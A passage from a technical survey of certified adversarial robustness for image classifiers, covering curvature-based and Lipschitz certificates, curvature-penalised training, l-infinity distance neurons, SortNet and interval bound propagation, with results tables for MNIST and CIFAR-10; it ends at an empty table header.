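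Randomised smoothing also removes the jumps. Singla and Feizi prove that smoothing any two-class decision with noise of strength σ gives a function whose Hessian eigenvalues lie between −1/σ² and 1/σ². However, a certificate for that function still depends on sampling.

### When the certificate is the exact distance

The closed form evaluates the network only at the image. Singla and Feizi's own certificate also evaluates it at other points and, for some images, gives the true distance to the boundary.

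The distance to the boundary with one rival is the solution of a constrained problem: minimise ½‖z − x‖² over all inputs z with f(z) = 0. This is hard because the boundary can have any shape. Singla and Feizi replace the constraint with a price η on the score difference and minimise

½‖z − x‖² + η · f(z)

over all z. On the boundary the second term is zero, so the minimum, d, cannot exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Every η therefore gives a valid certified radius of √(2d), and the aim is to find the η with the largest d. This is the dual problem.

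The curvature bound K makes the minimisation reliable. The objective's Hessian is the identity plus η times the Hessian of f. If η lies between −1/K and 1/K, none of its eigenvalues is negative, so the objective is convex and simple gradient steps lead to its global minimum. If the minimising point lies on the boundary, no other boundary point is closer to the input, and the certificate is exact.

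In one dimension, the linear function f = 1 − 0.5z has its boundary at a distance of 2 from an image at zero. If the only available curvature bound is a loose one, K = 1, the closed form gives a radius of 1.0. The dual allows η up to 1, where d is 0.875 and the radius is 1.32. If K is 0.25 or less, η can reach 4, and the radius is exactly 2.

More generally, solving the dual gives the exact distance if K times that distance is at most the slope of f at the nearest boundary point. This condition is hard to meet. For sigmoid networks trained on MNIST without a curvature penalty, Singla and Feizi obtained exact distances for 2.24% of test images with two layers, 0.12% with three and 0.01% with four. With a penalty, the share was between 20% and 44%.

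Singla and Feizi contrast this with exact checks on ReLU networks, which are NP-complete, and suggest that smooth activations may be critical for strong guarantees. The contrast holds only for images that meet the condition. Entesari and colleagues note that computing exact distances for smooth networks is in general intractable, and that the integer programming methods that work on small ReLU networks don't apply to smooth ones.

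If solved fully, the dual never gives a smaller radius than the closed form with the same K, but it takes more computation. Singla and Feizi try up to 30 values of η with up to 20 gradient steps each, while the closed form needs only one gradient per rival class. The closed form is also easy to differentiate during training.

### Fixing one of the two points

A Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, but a certificate only ever compares the image with perturbed versions of itself. Entesari and colleagues therefore define an anchored Lipschitz constant, in which one of the two points is always the image x. It is the smallest L for which

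‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖ for every δ.

For tanh, the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1, the slope at zero. The constant anchored at 2 is the slope of the steepest line from the point (2, tanh 2) to any other point on the curve. That line touches the curve near −0.77 and has a slope of about 0.58. The anchored constant holds at any distance from 2, so the certified radius isn't limited to a ball, as it would be with a local Lipschitz bound.

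The same idea applies to the gradient. The derivation of the quadratic floor compares gradients along the path only with the gradient at the image, so an anchored curvature constant can replace K without any other change. The composition rule becomes

curvature at x ≤ Lip(outer) · curvature(inner, at x) + curvature(outer, at inner(x)) · slope(inner, at x) · Lip(inner, at x).

The actual slope at the image now replaces one of the two Lip(inner) factors, and an anchored constant replaces the other. Only the outer function's Lipschitz constant still covers all inputs.

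Entesari and colleagues precompute the activation's anchored constants on a grid of points and look them up as needed. On fully connected MNIST networks of various depths, anchoring substantially lowered the Lipschitz and curvature bounds. The gain depends on the activation. For ReLU, a line from any negative input to a very large positive one has a slope close to 1, so the anchored constant is 1 everywhere. Like local bounds, anchored bounds require a new calculation for each image.

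### Certifying that an attack exists

The curvature bound limits how much the slope can fall as well as how much it can rise. An attacker who moves a distance r straight down the gradient of f is sure to reduce it to at most

m − g·r + (K/2)·r².

If g² ≥ 2Km, this reaches zero at

r = (g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K,

so the boundary is no further away than that. Entesari and colleagues call this an attack certificate. With m = 1, g = 0.5 and K = 0.1, the boundary is at most 2.76 away, and the ordinary certificate shows that it is at least 1.71 away. For the same m and g, an attack certificate exists only if K is 0.125 or less, so the method works mainly for images with a steep slope and a small margin.

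They tested it on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained for low curvature, with 56.19% clean accuracy. Of the correctly classified test images, 808 had an attack certificate, and for 645 of these the distance was at most 36/255. True robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 56.19% − 6.45% = 49.74%, and at least the certified accuracy of 47.16%.

A PGD attack on the same network gave a tighter upper limit of 48.46%. An attack certificate has the advantage of needing only one gradient and no search. On a 1-Lipschitz network, only about 150 of roughly 5,000 correctly classified images had an attack certificate, all with distances below 0.07.

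### The bound grows with depth

Curvature bounds contain the squares of the layer-norm products that make Lipschitz bounds vacuous. Singla and Feizi measured the effect in sigmoid networks trained in the standard way, with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. The table gives their MNIST results, with PGD and certified accuracy measured at a radius of 0.5.

| Layers | Mean curvature certificate | Mean CROWN certificate | Clean | PGD | Certified |
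|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 98.4% | 76.3% | 54.2% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 98.4% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 | 98.4% | 83.3% | 0.0% |

The curvature certificate is much larger than CROWN's with two layers, but more than 40 times smaller with four. The deeper networks are no easier to attack, so the certificate shrinks because the bound gets looser. Part of the drop from two layers to three may come from the change of formula, because the tighter calculation with two fixed matrices works only for two layers. Tanh networks did worse, with mean certificates of 0.400, 0.012 and 0.0003 for two, three and four layers. On CIFAR-10, the means for sigmoid networks were 0.382, 0.014 and 0.0019.

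These means are averages over 150 correctly classified images and consider only the runner-up class, so certificates against all rivals could be smaller.

Singla and Feizi also compared K with the largest curvature they could find at the test images, using networks they had trained on adversarial images but without a curvature penalty.

| Layers | Sigmoid: curvature found | Sigmoid: K | Ratio | Tanh: curvature found | Tanh: K | Ratio |
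|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 | 12.8 | 108 | 8 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 | 134 | 17,768 | 133 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 3,949 | 914 | 37,148,156 | 40,657 |

When the network goes from two to four sigmoid layers, the curvature found rises 12-fold and K rises almost 4,800-fold. With K = 343,582, the closed form gives an image with a margin of 10 a radius of at most √(20/343,582), or 0.0076. If K were as low as 87, the limit would be 0.48.

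If every layer has norm n, adding a layer multiplies the curvature bound K by roughly n². Because of the square root in the radius formula, this divides the radius by about n. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant has the same effect, so knowing the gradient at the image doesn't solve the problem of depth.

Tighter calculations help only to a degree. When Singla and Feizi bounded the second derivatives only near each image, certified accuracy for the ordinary two-layer sigmoid network rose from 54.2% to 58.1%, but extending the method directly to deeper networks brought no significant gain. In *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) combine local bounds of this kind with the loop transformation from LipLT and use the result for reachability analysis, the study of what outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. The composition rule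 of Entesari and colleagues also multiplies Lipschitz constants. They report no certified accuracy at 36/255 for either their convolutional or their fully connected CIFAR-10 network, both ordinarily trained.

Entesari and Fazlyab compute the Hessian at the input as well as the gradient, and bound how fast the Hessian can change. This leaves an error that grows with the cube of the distance. They tested the method on a drone controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. Their program divides the input region into smaller boxes until its bounds are tight enough. At the looser of two tolerances, using the Hessian cut the number of boxes from 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At the stricter tolerance, the running time hardly changed. Depth is likely to be a problem here too, because the new bound contains the cube of the Lipschitz constant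 of the preceding layers.

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, each Lipschitz constant in the composition rule is at most 1, so the products drop out and the curvature bound is the sum of the layers' own curvatures. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar sum for networks used in control, and notes that it is exact only in degenerate cases. The other remedy is to penalise K during training, which raised the mean certificate of Singla and Feizi's four-layer sigmoid network from 0.0045 to 1.05.

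## Training smooth networks for low curvature

With three or more layers, an ordinarily trained smooth network has a curvature bound too large to certify any image at the usual radii. The remedy is the same as for the Lipschitz constant, which is to add the bound to the training loss. Singla and Feizi use

loss = cross-entropy + γ · K,

where K bounds the curvature of the score difference between an image's true class and its strongest rival, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. K is built from matrix norms, absolute values and products, so a training program can differentiate it. The gradient of each norm comes from power iteration, as for a Lipschitz penalty.

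The squares in the bound make this penalty act unevenly on the layers. For a network with three layers of weights, the bound is

K = c · (‖W1‖² · S1 + a² · ‖W1‖² · ‖W2‖² · S2),

where a and c are the limits on the activation's first and second derivatives, S1 comes from the absolute values of W2 and W3, and S2 comes from W3 alone. Shrinking W1 by 1% lowers K by about 2%, and shrinking W3 by 1% lowers it by 1%. W2 falls in between. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant would fall by 1% whichever layer shrank.

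As with a Lipschitz penalty, scaling down the scores lowers K without enlarging any certified radius. Entesari and colleagues describe a loss that avoids this problem by rewarding the certified radius of each correctly classified training image. The closed form for the radius is differentiable, but it contains the gradient of the scores at the image, which takes a lot of computation to find for every training image. They therefore penalise K as well.

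### Turning the growth with depth into a sum

Under the composition rule described earlier, the layers' Lipschitz constants multiply the curvature bound. Suppose each of ten layers has curvature 0.5 and Lipschitz constant 2. The bound is 0.5 after one layer, 3 after two, 14 after three and about 262,000 after ten. If each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound after ten layers is the sum of their curvatures, 10 · 0.5 = 5. The penalty then only has to lower a sum of separate terms, one per layer, and the program no longer needs to compute Lipschitz constants for partial networks.

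A network built this way already has a useful Lipschitz certificate, because no score difference can change by more than √2 times the change in the input. The curvature certificate helps only if it gives a larger radius. For an image with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.7, the Lipschitz radius is 0.354, and the curvature radius is larger only if the curvature bound for the score difference is below about 4.

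### Training on worst-case perturbations

Singla and Feizi also combine the penalty with adversarial training, in a method they call curvature-based robust training, or CRT. For each training image x, the attack looks for the point z within distance ρ where the score difference f is lowest. It does this by minimising

f(z) + (η/2) · (‖z − x‖² − ρ²)

over all z. If η is at least K, this function is convex and gradient steps lead to its minimum. If the minimum lies exactly at distance ρ, no perturbation of that size lowers f further, so the attack has provably found the worst case. The network then trains on z instead of x.

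This attack also depends on a small K. At the minimum, the distance ‖z − x‖ equals the slope of f at z divided by η, so it is at most the slope divided by K. With K = 343,582, as in the four-layer sigmoid network described earlier, even a slope of 100 would move the input by at most 0.0003. Adversarial training of this kind therefore has almost no effect on a deep network trained without the penalty. With a large enough γ, the attack found the provable worst case at radius 0.5 for every MNIST test image, in networks with two, three and four layers.

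### Results on MNIST

The table shows the separate effects of the penalty and the attack for sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. The PGD and certified accuracies are for an l2 radius of 0.5, and the penalty weight is 0.01 where a penalty is used.

| Layers | Training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 98.37% | 76.28% | 54.17% |
| 2 | penalty only | 98.08% | 88.82% | 83.53% |
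| 2 | attack only | 98.77% | 96.17% | 95.04% |
| 2 | penalty and attack | 98.57% | 96.28% | 95.59% |
| 3 | ordinary | 98.37% | 85.19% | 0.00% |
| 3 | penalty only | 97.71% | 91.49% | 88.33% |
| 3 | attack only | 98.52% | 90.26% | 0.00% |
| 3 | penalty and attack | 98.23% | 95.70% | 94.99% |
| 4 | ordinary | 98.39% | 83.27% | 0.00% |
| 4 | penalty only | 97.41% | 91.71% | 89.61% |
| 4 | attack only | 98.22% | 83.04% | 0.00% |
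| 4 | penalty and attack | 97.83% | 94.65% | 93.41% |

In two-layer networks, training with the attack alone gives almost all of the improvement. With three or four layers, certified accuracy is zero without the penalty. The penalty alone raises it to almost 90% and lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point. PGD accuracy also rises, so the penalty makes the network more robust as well as tightening the bound. In the four-layer networks trained with the attack, adding the penalty lowered the largest curvature found at the test images from 87 to 1.7 and K from 343,582 to 10.2. The ratio of K to that curvature therefore fell from almost 4,000 to 6.

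Ordinary adversarial training does not have this effect. A three-layer network trained on PGD attacks had 96.14% PGD accuracy, slightly higher than that of any three-layer network in the table, but its certified accuracy was zero.

The sample of 150 correctly classified images mentioned earlier applies only to Singla and Feizi's mean certificates. The accuracies must come from a larger sample, because no whole number of images out of 150 gives 88.33%. They are consistent with the full test set of 10,000 images.

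The certified accuracies, like the mean certificates, are calculated against only the runner-up class. This probably matters little on average, since the three-layer CRT network's mean certificate was 1.24 against the runner-up and 1.55 against a randomly chosen class. Still, the accuracies may be slightly too high as guarantees against every class.

Two entries for this network in the paper's main results are probably misprints. The mean certificates are the same as in the row above, with 1.08 where two appendix tables have 1.24. The clean accuracy is 97.23%, but three appendix tables have 98.23%.

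The usual MNIST radius of 1.58 is much harder to certify. When K dominates the radius formula, K must be about nine times smaller to triple the radius at the same margin. Singla and Feizi therefore needed larger penalty weights for their deeper networks, which used softplus activations and CRT.

| Layers | γ | Clean | Certified at 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 98.68% | 69.79% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 98.26% | 14.21% |
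| 3 | 0.03 | 97.82% | 50.72% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.43% | 57.78% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 97.80% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 97.09% | 29.64% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 96.33% | 44.44% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.60% | 53.19% |

For the three- and four-layer networks, certified accuracy was still rising at the largest penalty weight, so a stronger penalty might have raised it further. Even so, both did worse than the two-layer network, which had the highest clean and certified accuracy.

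Singla and Feizi compared these networks with COAP and CROWN-IBP, two earlier methods that carry bounds on each neuron's value through the network. On networks of the same size, the two methods certified at most 45% of the test images, with clean accuracy of about 90% or less. The two-layer result is also higher than the 63.4% that Fazlyab and colleagues later reported for a convolutional network trained with CRM, although the CRM certificates cover all rival classes.

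Shallow, fully connected networks work well enough on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. With the penalty and no adversarial training, Singla and Feizi's three-layer sigmoid network certified 18.28% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5, compared with none before. Its clean accuracy was only 50.31%. The radius is 3.5 times the usual one for this dataset.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues' method also works for convolutional networks. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over two runs. 6C2F has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, and 6F has six fully connected layers. Lip-3C1F has four residual layers, three of them convolutional, and a construction called SLL makes each layer 1-Lipschitz.

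| Architecture | Training | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6C2F | ordinary | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6C2F | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| 6C2F | curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6F | ordinary | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6F | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| 6F | curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
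| Lip-3C1F | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Lip-3C1F | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

On 6C2F, training with the curvature penalty gives a certified accuracy 13 percentage points higher than CRM at the smallest radius. But Fazlyab and colleagues reported 64.16% for CRM on a network with the same layers, far above both figures. The two papers share two authors, and the difference between their CRM results seems to come from the set-up.

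| | Fazlyab and colleagues | Entesari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | smooth, type not stated |
| Data augmentation | yes | none mentioned |
| Passes through the data | 400, with a warm-up of 10 | 1,000, no warm-up mentioned |
| Learning rate | 0.001, falling to 0.000001 | 0.0001, falling to 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 512 | 256 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary 6C2F | 87.5% | 79.95% |
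| Clean accuracy, CRM | 74.82% | 58.57% |
| Certified accuracy, CRM | 64.16% | 36.25% |

Networks trained with the curvature penalty need a smooth activation, because ReLU has no curvature bound. Entesari and colleagues presumably used the same activation for CRM, which works with any activation whose slope is bounded. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the activation and how much from the rest of the training. Even the ordinary network is 7.5 points less accurate in the later paper, so part of the gap isn't due to CRM. CRM is also very sensitive to its penalty weight, and an unsuitable value could have lowered its result further.

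Entesari and colleagues adjusted the weight of the curvature penalty during training, raising it when training accuracy was above 60% and lowering it when accuracy was below. This explains why the networks' clean accuracy ended up near 60%. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a network with 61.15% clean accuracy could not have matched CRM's 64.16%, however tight its certificate. The experiment shows that the curvature penalty beat CRM under one training set-up, but not that it beats CRM at CRM's best.

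The two Lip-3C1F rows give a cleaner comparison, because the penalty was added to a network that was already 1-Lipschitz. It lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points at 36/255, 4.3 at 72/255 and 5.1 at 108/255, so it seems most useful for larger radii. All of these results are well below those of the best 1-Lipschitz networks. For example, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% at the same three radii.

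The curvature-penalised networks appear to be limited more by low accuracy than by loose certificates. On the six-layer network that Entesari and colleagues tested with attack certificates, certified accuracy at 36/255 was only 1.3 points below PGD accuracy, so a perfect certificate could add at most 1.3 points. The CRM network of Fazlyab and colleagues has a larger gap of about 8 points, but its certified and PGD accuracies are both much higher. On a 6F network trained with the penalty, the curvature certificate was also larger than the Lipschitz certificate for every test image.

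As of December 2026, there appear to be no published curvature certificates for Tiny ImageNet, and the most recent for any image dataset appear to be those of Entesari and colleagues. The 2026 method of Entesari and Fazlyab, which also bounds how fast the curvature changes, has been tried only on a drone controller. One obstacle is the number of classes. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one forward pass per certificate, whereas the curvature certificate also needs a gradient for each rival class, or 199 gradients per image on Tiny ImageNet. Recent progress on that dataset has come from 1-Lipschitz networks such as the one in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose activation is based on the absolute value and is not smooth.

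### Lower curvature without certificates

Other researchers have lowered curvature to make networks harder to attack, without certifying them. CURE, a 2019 method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises an estimate of the curvature at each training image. The penalty doesn't limit the curvature elsewhere, so CURE doesn't guarantee robustness.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, aimed to lower curvature everywhere at less cost. They measure curvature as the norm of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so that scaling a function doesn't change the result. Their networks use a shifted softplus,

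(1/β) · log((1 + e^(βx)) / 2),

which approaches the straight line x/2 as β goes to zero and ReLU as β grows. The shift keeps the output at zero when the input is zero. Without it, a stack of n softplus functions would turn an input of zero into log(n + 1)/β, which is very large for small β. Training learns a separate β for each activation layer and penalises the sum of these values. The convolutional and fully connected layers have spectral norm 1, and the normalisation layers have learned limits on their Lipschitz constants, which a second penalty keeps small.

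Srinivas and colleagues derive an upper bound on curvature, but it multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the normalisation layers and grows exponentially with depth. They therefore penalise a simple sum, which works better in training but is not a curvature bound. They test robustness with attacks and do not certify it. The table gives their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with curvature and gradient length averaged over the test images and PGD accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.1.

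| Training | Curvature | Gradient length | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 270.9 | 19.7 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| low-curvature | 69.5 | 22.0 | 77.2% | 39.7% |
| gradient penalty | 89.5 | 8.9 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| low-curvature and gradient penalty | 25.3 | 9.9 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| adversarial training | 63.8 | 8.0 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

Cutting the curvature to a quarter raised PGD accuracy by only about two points, while penalising the gradient raised it by more than 23. This may be because, in the certificate formula, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the slope even when the curvature is zero, and low-curvature training slightly increased the slope. Combining the two penalties came within about a point of adversarial training and took 350 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 500 for adversarial training.

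## Guarantees against l-infinity perturbations

The certificates so far cover perturbations of limited l2 length. An l-infinity limit of e lets an attacker change all d pixel values by e at once, which gives the perturbation an l2 length of e · √d. An l2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d. The table converts the usual radii in both directions.

| Dataset | √d | Usual l2 radius | l-infinity radius it guarantees | Usual l-infinity radii | l2 radius needed for these |
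|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 1.58 | 0.056 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 2.8 and 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 111/255 and 443/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 110.9 | 36/255 | 0.32/255 | 1/255 | 111/255 |

For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the guaranteed l-infinity radius is less than one intensity step, so the original is the only image within that radius that an ordinary image file can store.

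On MNIST, converting an l2 certificate can't give a guarantee at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, however good the certificate is. Leino and colleagues' separation condition would require differently labelled images to be more than 16.8 apart in l2 distance. MNIST pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the root-mean-square distance between two random images is at most √(2 · 784) · 0.31, or about 12. The corresponding l-infinity condition requires only that at least one pixel differ by more than 0.6. Two different digits almost always meet it, because the strokes are nearly white and the background is black.

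Converting l2 guarantees to l-infinity guarantees works better on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. The block-reflector network mentioned earlier certifies 42.5% of test images at an l2 radius of 108/255, so it certifies slightly fewer at the 111/255 that the conversion requires. Methods designed for the l-infinity norm certify more than 64%.

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation never exceeds its l2 norm, so an l-infinity certificate of 0.3 is also an l2 certificate of 0.3. This is far below the usual l2 radius of 1.58 for MNIST.

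### Lipschitz and curvature certificates in the l-infinity norm

A more direct approach is to measure every layer in the l-infinity norm. If each input of a linear layer changes by at most e, output i changes by at most e · Σ|Wij|, summed over the inputs j. The change reaches this limit when every input moves by e in the direction of its weight's sign, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute row sum of W. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 1) has absolute row sums of 3 and 4, so its constant is 4. This calculation is exact and needs no power iteration. Luo and colleagues prove that the composition rule holds in every p-norm, so multiplying the layers' constants again gives an upper bound on the network's constant.

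The margin certificate has a factor of 2 instead of √2 because each score can now move by the full L‖δ‖, so the certified radius is margin / (2L).

Pairwise constants avoid that factor. Let g be the gradient of a score difference. A small perturbation whose entries are at most e in absolute value changes the score difference by at most about e · Σ|gi|, or e times the l1 norm of g. The pairwise constant is the largest l1 norm of g over all inputs. Entesari and colleagues give the general rule that a certificate for perturbations measured in a p-norm uses the gradient's p*-norm, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1.

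The advantage over conversion depends on how many pixels the gradient involves. Suppose a linear score difference on MNIST has a margin of 1 and a slope of 0.02 for each of the 784 pixels. The gradient has an l2 norm of 0.56 and an l1 norm of 15.7, so the l2 radius is 1.79 and the l-infinity radius is 0.064, the same as conversion gives. If the score difference instead depends on only 49 pixels, with a slope of 0.08 each, the l2 norm is still 0.56 but the l1 norm falls to 3.92. The l-infinity radius is 0.255, four times what conversion gives.

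The curvature certificate has the same closed form, with the l1 norm of the gradient in place of its l2 norm. K must then limit how much the gradient can change in the l1 norm per unit of l-infinity change in the input. Multiplying an l2 curvature bound by d gives a valid K, because the perturbation and the gradient each contribute a factor of √d. On MNIST, where d = 784, this makes K 784 times larger. The image experiments with curvature certificates described earlier all use l2 radii.

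### Why the product bound is looser

A rotation has l2 norm 1, so a network can mix its inputs by rotating them without loosening the l2 product bound, but this mixing alone loosens the l-infinity bound. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), each with an absolute sum of 1.41, so its l-infinity norm is 1.41. Applying this rotation and then reversing it leaves every input unchanged, but the product bound is 1.41 · 1.41 = 2. With 1,024 inputs, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have absolute value 1/32 has an l-infinity norm of 32, and applying it and then its inverse gives a bound of 1,024 for a function whose true constant is 1.

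The argument that Kuang and colleagues used for chains of linear layers also applies to the l-infinity norm. The bound for a chain that leaves every input unchanged is exact only if each layer stretches all changes by the same factor. In the l-infinity norm, matrices that do this can only reorder the values, flip signs and multiply everything by one number. Such layers can't combine information from different pixels, so the bound for a useful network will usually be somewhat loose.

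Kuang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Their l-infinity penalty left the bound at about three times the steepest slope found, compared with 1.1 times for the l2 penalty. The l-infinity penalty still evened out the row sums within each weight matrix and cut the steepest slope found from 301 to 46.

Even at a radius of 1/32, the network had 97.0% PGD accuracy but only 19.1% certified accuracy. The doubts about their l2 figures also apply here. On the usual pixel scale, this radius may be only about 0.01, a tenth of the smaller MNIST radius, and the certificate may lack the factor of 2.

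### Neurons that measure distance

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

output = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

The neuron finds the largest absolute difference between an entry of the input x and the corresponding entry of w, then adds a bias. By the triangle inequality, moving x by e changes its distance to w by at most e, whatever the values in w. So no output of the layer can change by more than e, and a stack of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The certified radius is half the margin and takes one forward pass to compute.

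The guarantee is specific to the l-infinity norm. If the neurons computed l2 distances, each output would still change by at most ‖δ‖, but the l2 change across all n outputs could reach √n · ‖δ‖.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) cites a proof that these networks can in principle approximate any function with a suitable Lipschitz constant. However, they are difficult to train because a neuron's output depends only on the input value that differs most from its entry in w, so each image provides a gradient for just one weight per neuron.

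The remedy is to train with the p-norm distance,

(Σ |xi − wi|^p)^(1/p) + b,

and raise p during training until the maximum can replace it. Suppose the two largest differences are 0.9 and 0.8. At p = 8, the smaller one gets 44% as much gradient as the larger, so both weights learn. At p = 100, it gets less than 0.001% as much.

The 1-Lipschitz guarantee doesn't hold while p is finite. A layer with 784 inputs can amplify an l-infinity change by up to 784^(1/p), which is 2.3 at p = 8. Five such layers could amplify it 64-fold, so the certificate is valid only once the network uses the true maximum.

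SortNet, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets more inputs affect each neuron. A neuron adds a bias to each input, takes the absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest. Its output is

w1 · s1 + w2 · s2 + … + wd · sd, where |w1| + |w2| + … + |wd| ≤ 1

and s1, s2 and so on are the sorted values. If no input moves by more than e, the k-th largest value doesn't either, whatever happens to the order. The weighted sum therefore moves by at most e, and the neuron is 1-Lipschitz. With w1 = 1 and all other weights zero, it computes an l-infinity distance.

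SortNet uses weights that shrink geometrically, wk = (1 − ρ) · ρ^(k−1). With ρ = 0.3, the largest value has a weight of 0.7, the next 0.21 and the third 0.063. These weights make it possible to train without sorting, because dropping each input at random with probability ρ and taking the largest remaining value gives exactly the weighted sum on average.

### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the box of all permitted images and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, without using a Lipschitz constant. If the inputs of a linear layer have ranges with centres c and half-widths h, the outputs have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an activation that never decreases, such as ReLU, softplus or tanh, IBP applies the function to both ends of each range. The last step gives a lower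 limit for every score difference, and if all of these are positive, the prediction is certified for the whole box.

For example, suppose a network has two input pixels and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), and outputs the first neuron minus the second. At the image (0.5, 0.3) with e = 0.1, the first neuron ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 and the second from 0 to 0.4. IBP therefore gives the output a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and an upper bound of 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. But the output here equals 2·x2, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8. IBP overestimates the range because it treats the two neurons as independent, although they depend on the same pixels.

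At the image (0.3, 0.5), the second neuron is off throughout the box, and IBP gives the exact range, 0.6 to 1.0. The l-infinity product bound is 2 · 2 = 4 at both images, so it allows the output to change by 0.4 in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 1.2 here. IBP's ranges are never wider than those from the product bound, because each layer multiplies the largest half-width by at most its row-sum norm.

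IBP training computes the cross-entropy from the lower bounds on the score differences, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss in the box. The box starts very small and grows gradually, because starting at full size would make training unstable.

Methods that bound each neuron with sloping lines instead of constants give tighter bounds, but training with them generally produces worse networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two findings that help explain this. Tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise, and training with IBP tightens the IBP bounds themselves. The l2 product penalty similarly tightens the product bound.

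### Combining boxes with attacks

Training on IBP alone restricts the network so much that clean accuracy suffers. Newer methods therefore combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack),

while SABR finds an adversarial image and propagates a smaller box around it. An older method, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores.

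The MTL-IBP and SABR losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee has to come from a separate check after training. The usual tool is a complete verifier based on branch and bound. It computes bounds for the whole box and, if they are inconclusive, splits the problem according to whether a chosen ReLU is on or off. It repeats this until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

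This check matters most at small radii. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists results for an MTL-IBP network trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A fast, incomplete verifier certified 51.4% of the test images, and a complete one certified 63.2%. For a network trained at 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%.

Complete verification is slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy unchanged.

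Another recent improvement is to train a network with help from a teacher, which has the same architecture but has had only adversarial training. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adds a loss term that pulls the new network's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this method (CC-Dist) raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% over six runs. The teacher had 88.2% clean accuracy, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 test images De Palma tried. Melis and colleagues match the teacher's class probabilities instead of its hidden layer, and report up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than with hidden-layer matching in the same set-up.

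### Results on the three datasets

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The results for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched 300 settings per method and benchmark. For each of these methods, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy that they list. The CC-Dist and SortNet results come from De Palma's comparison, which has no MNIST figures.

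| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
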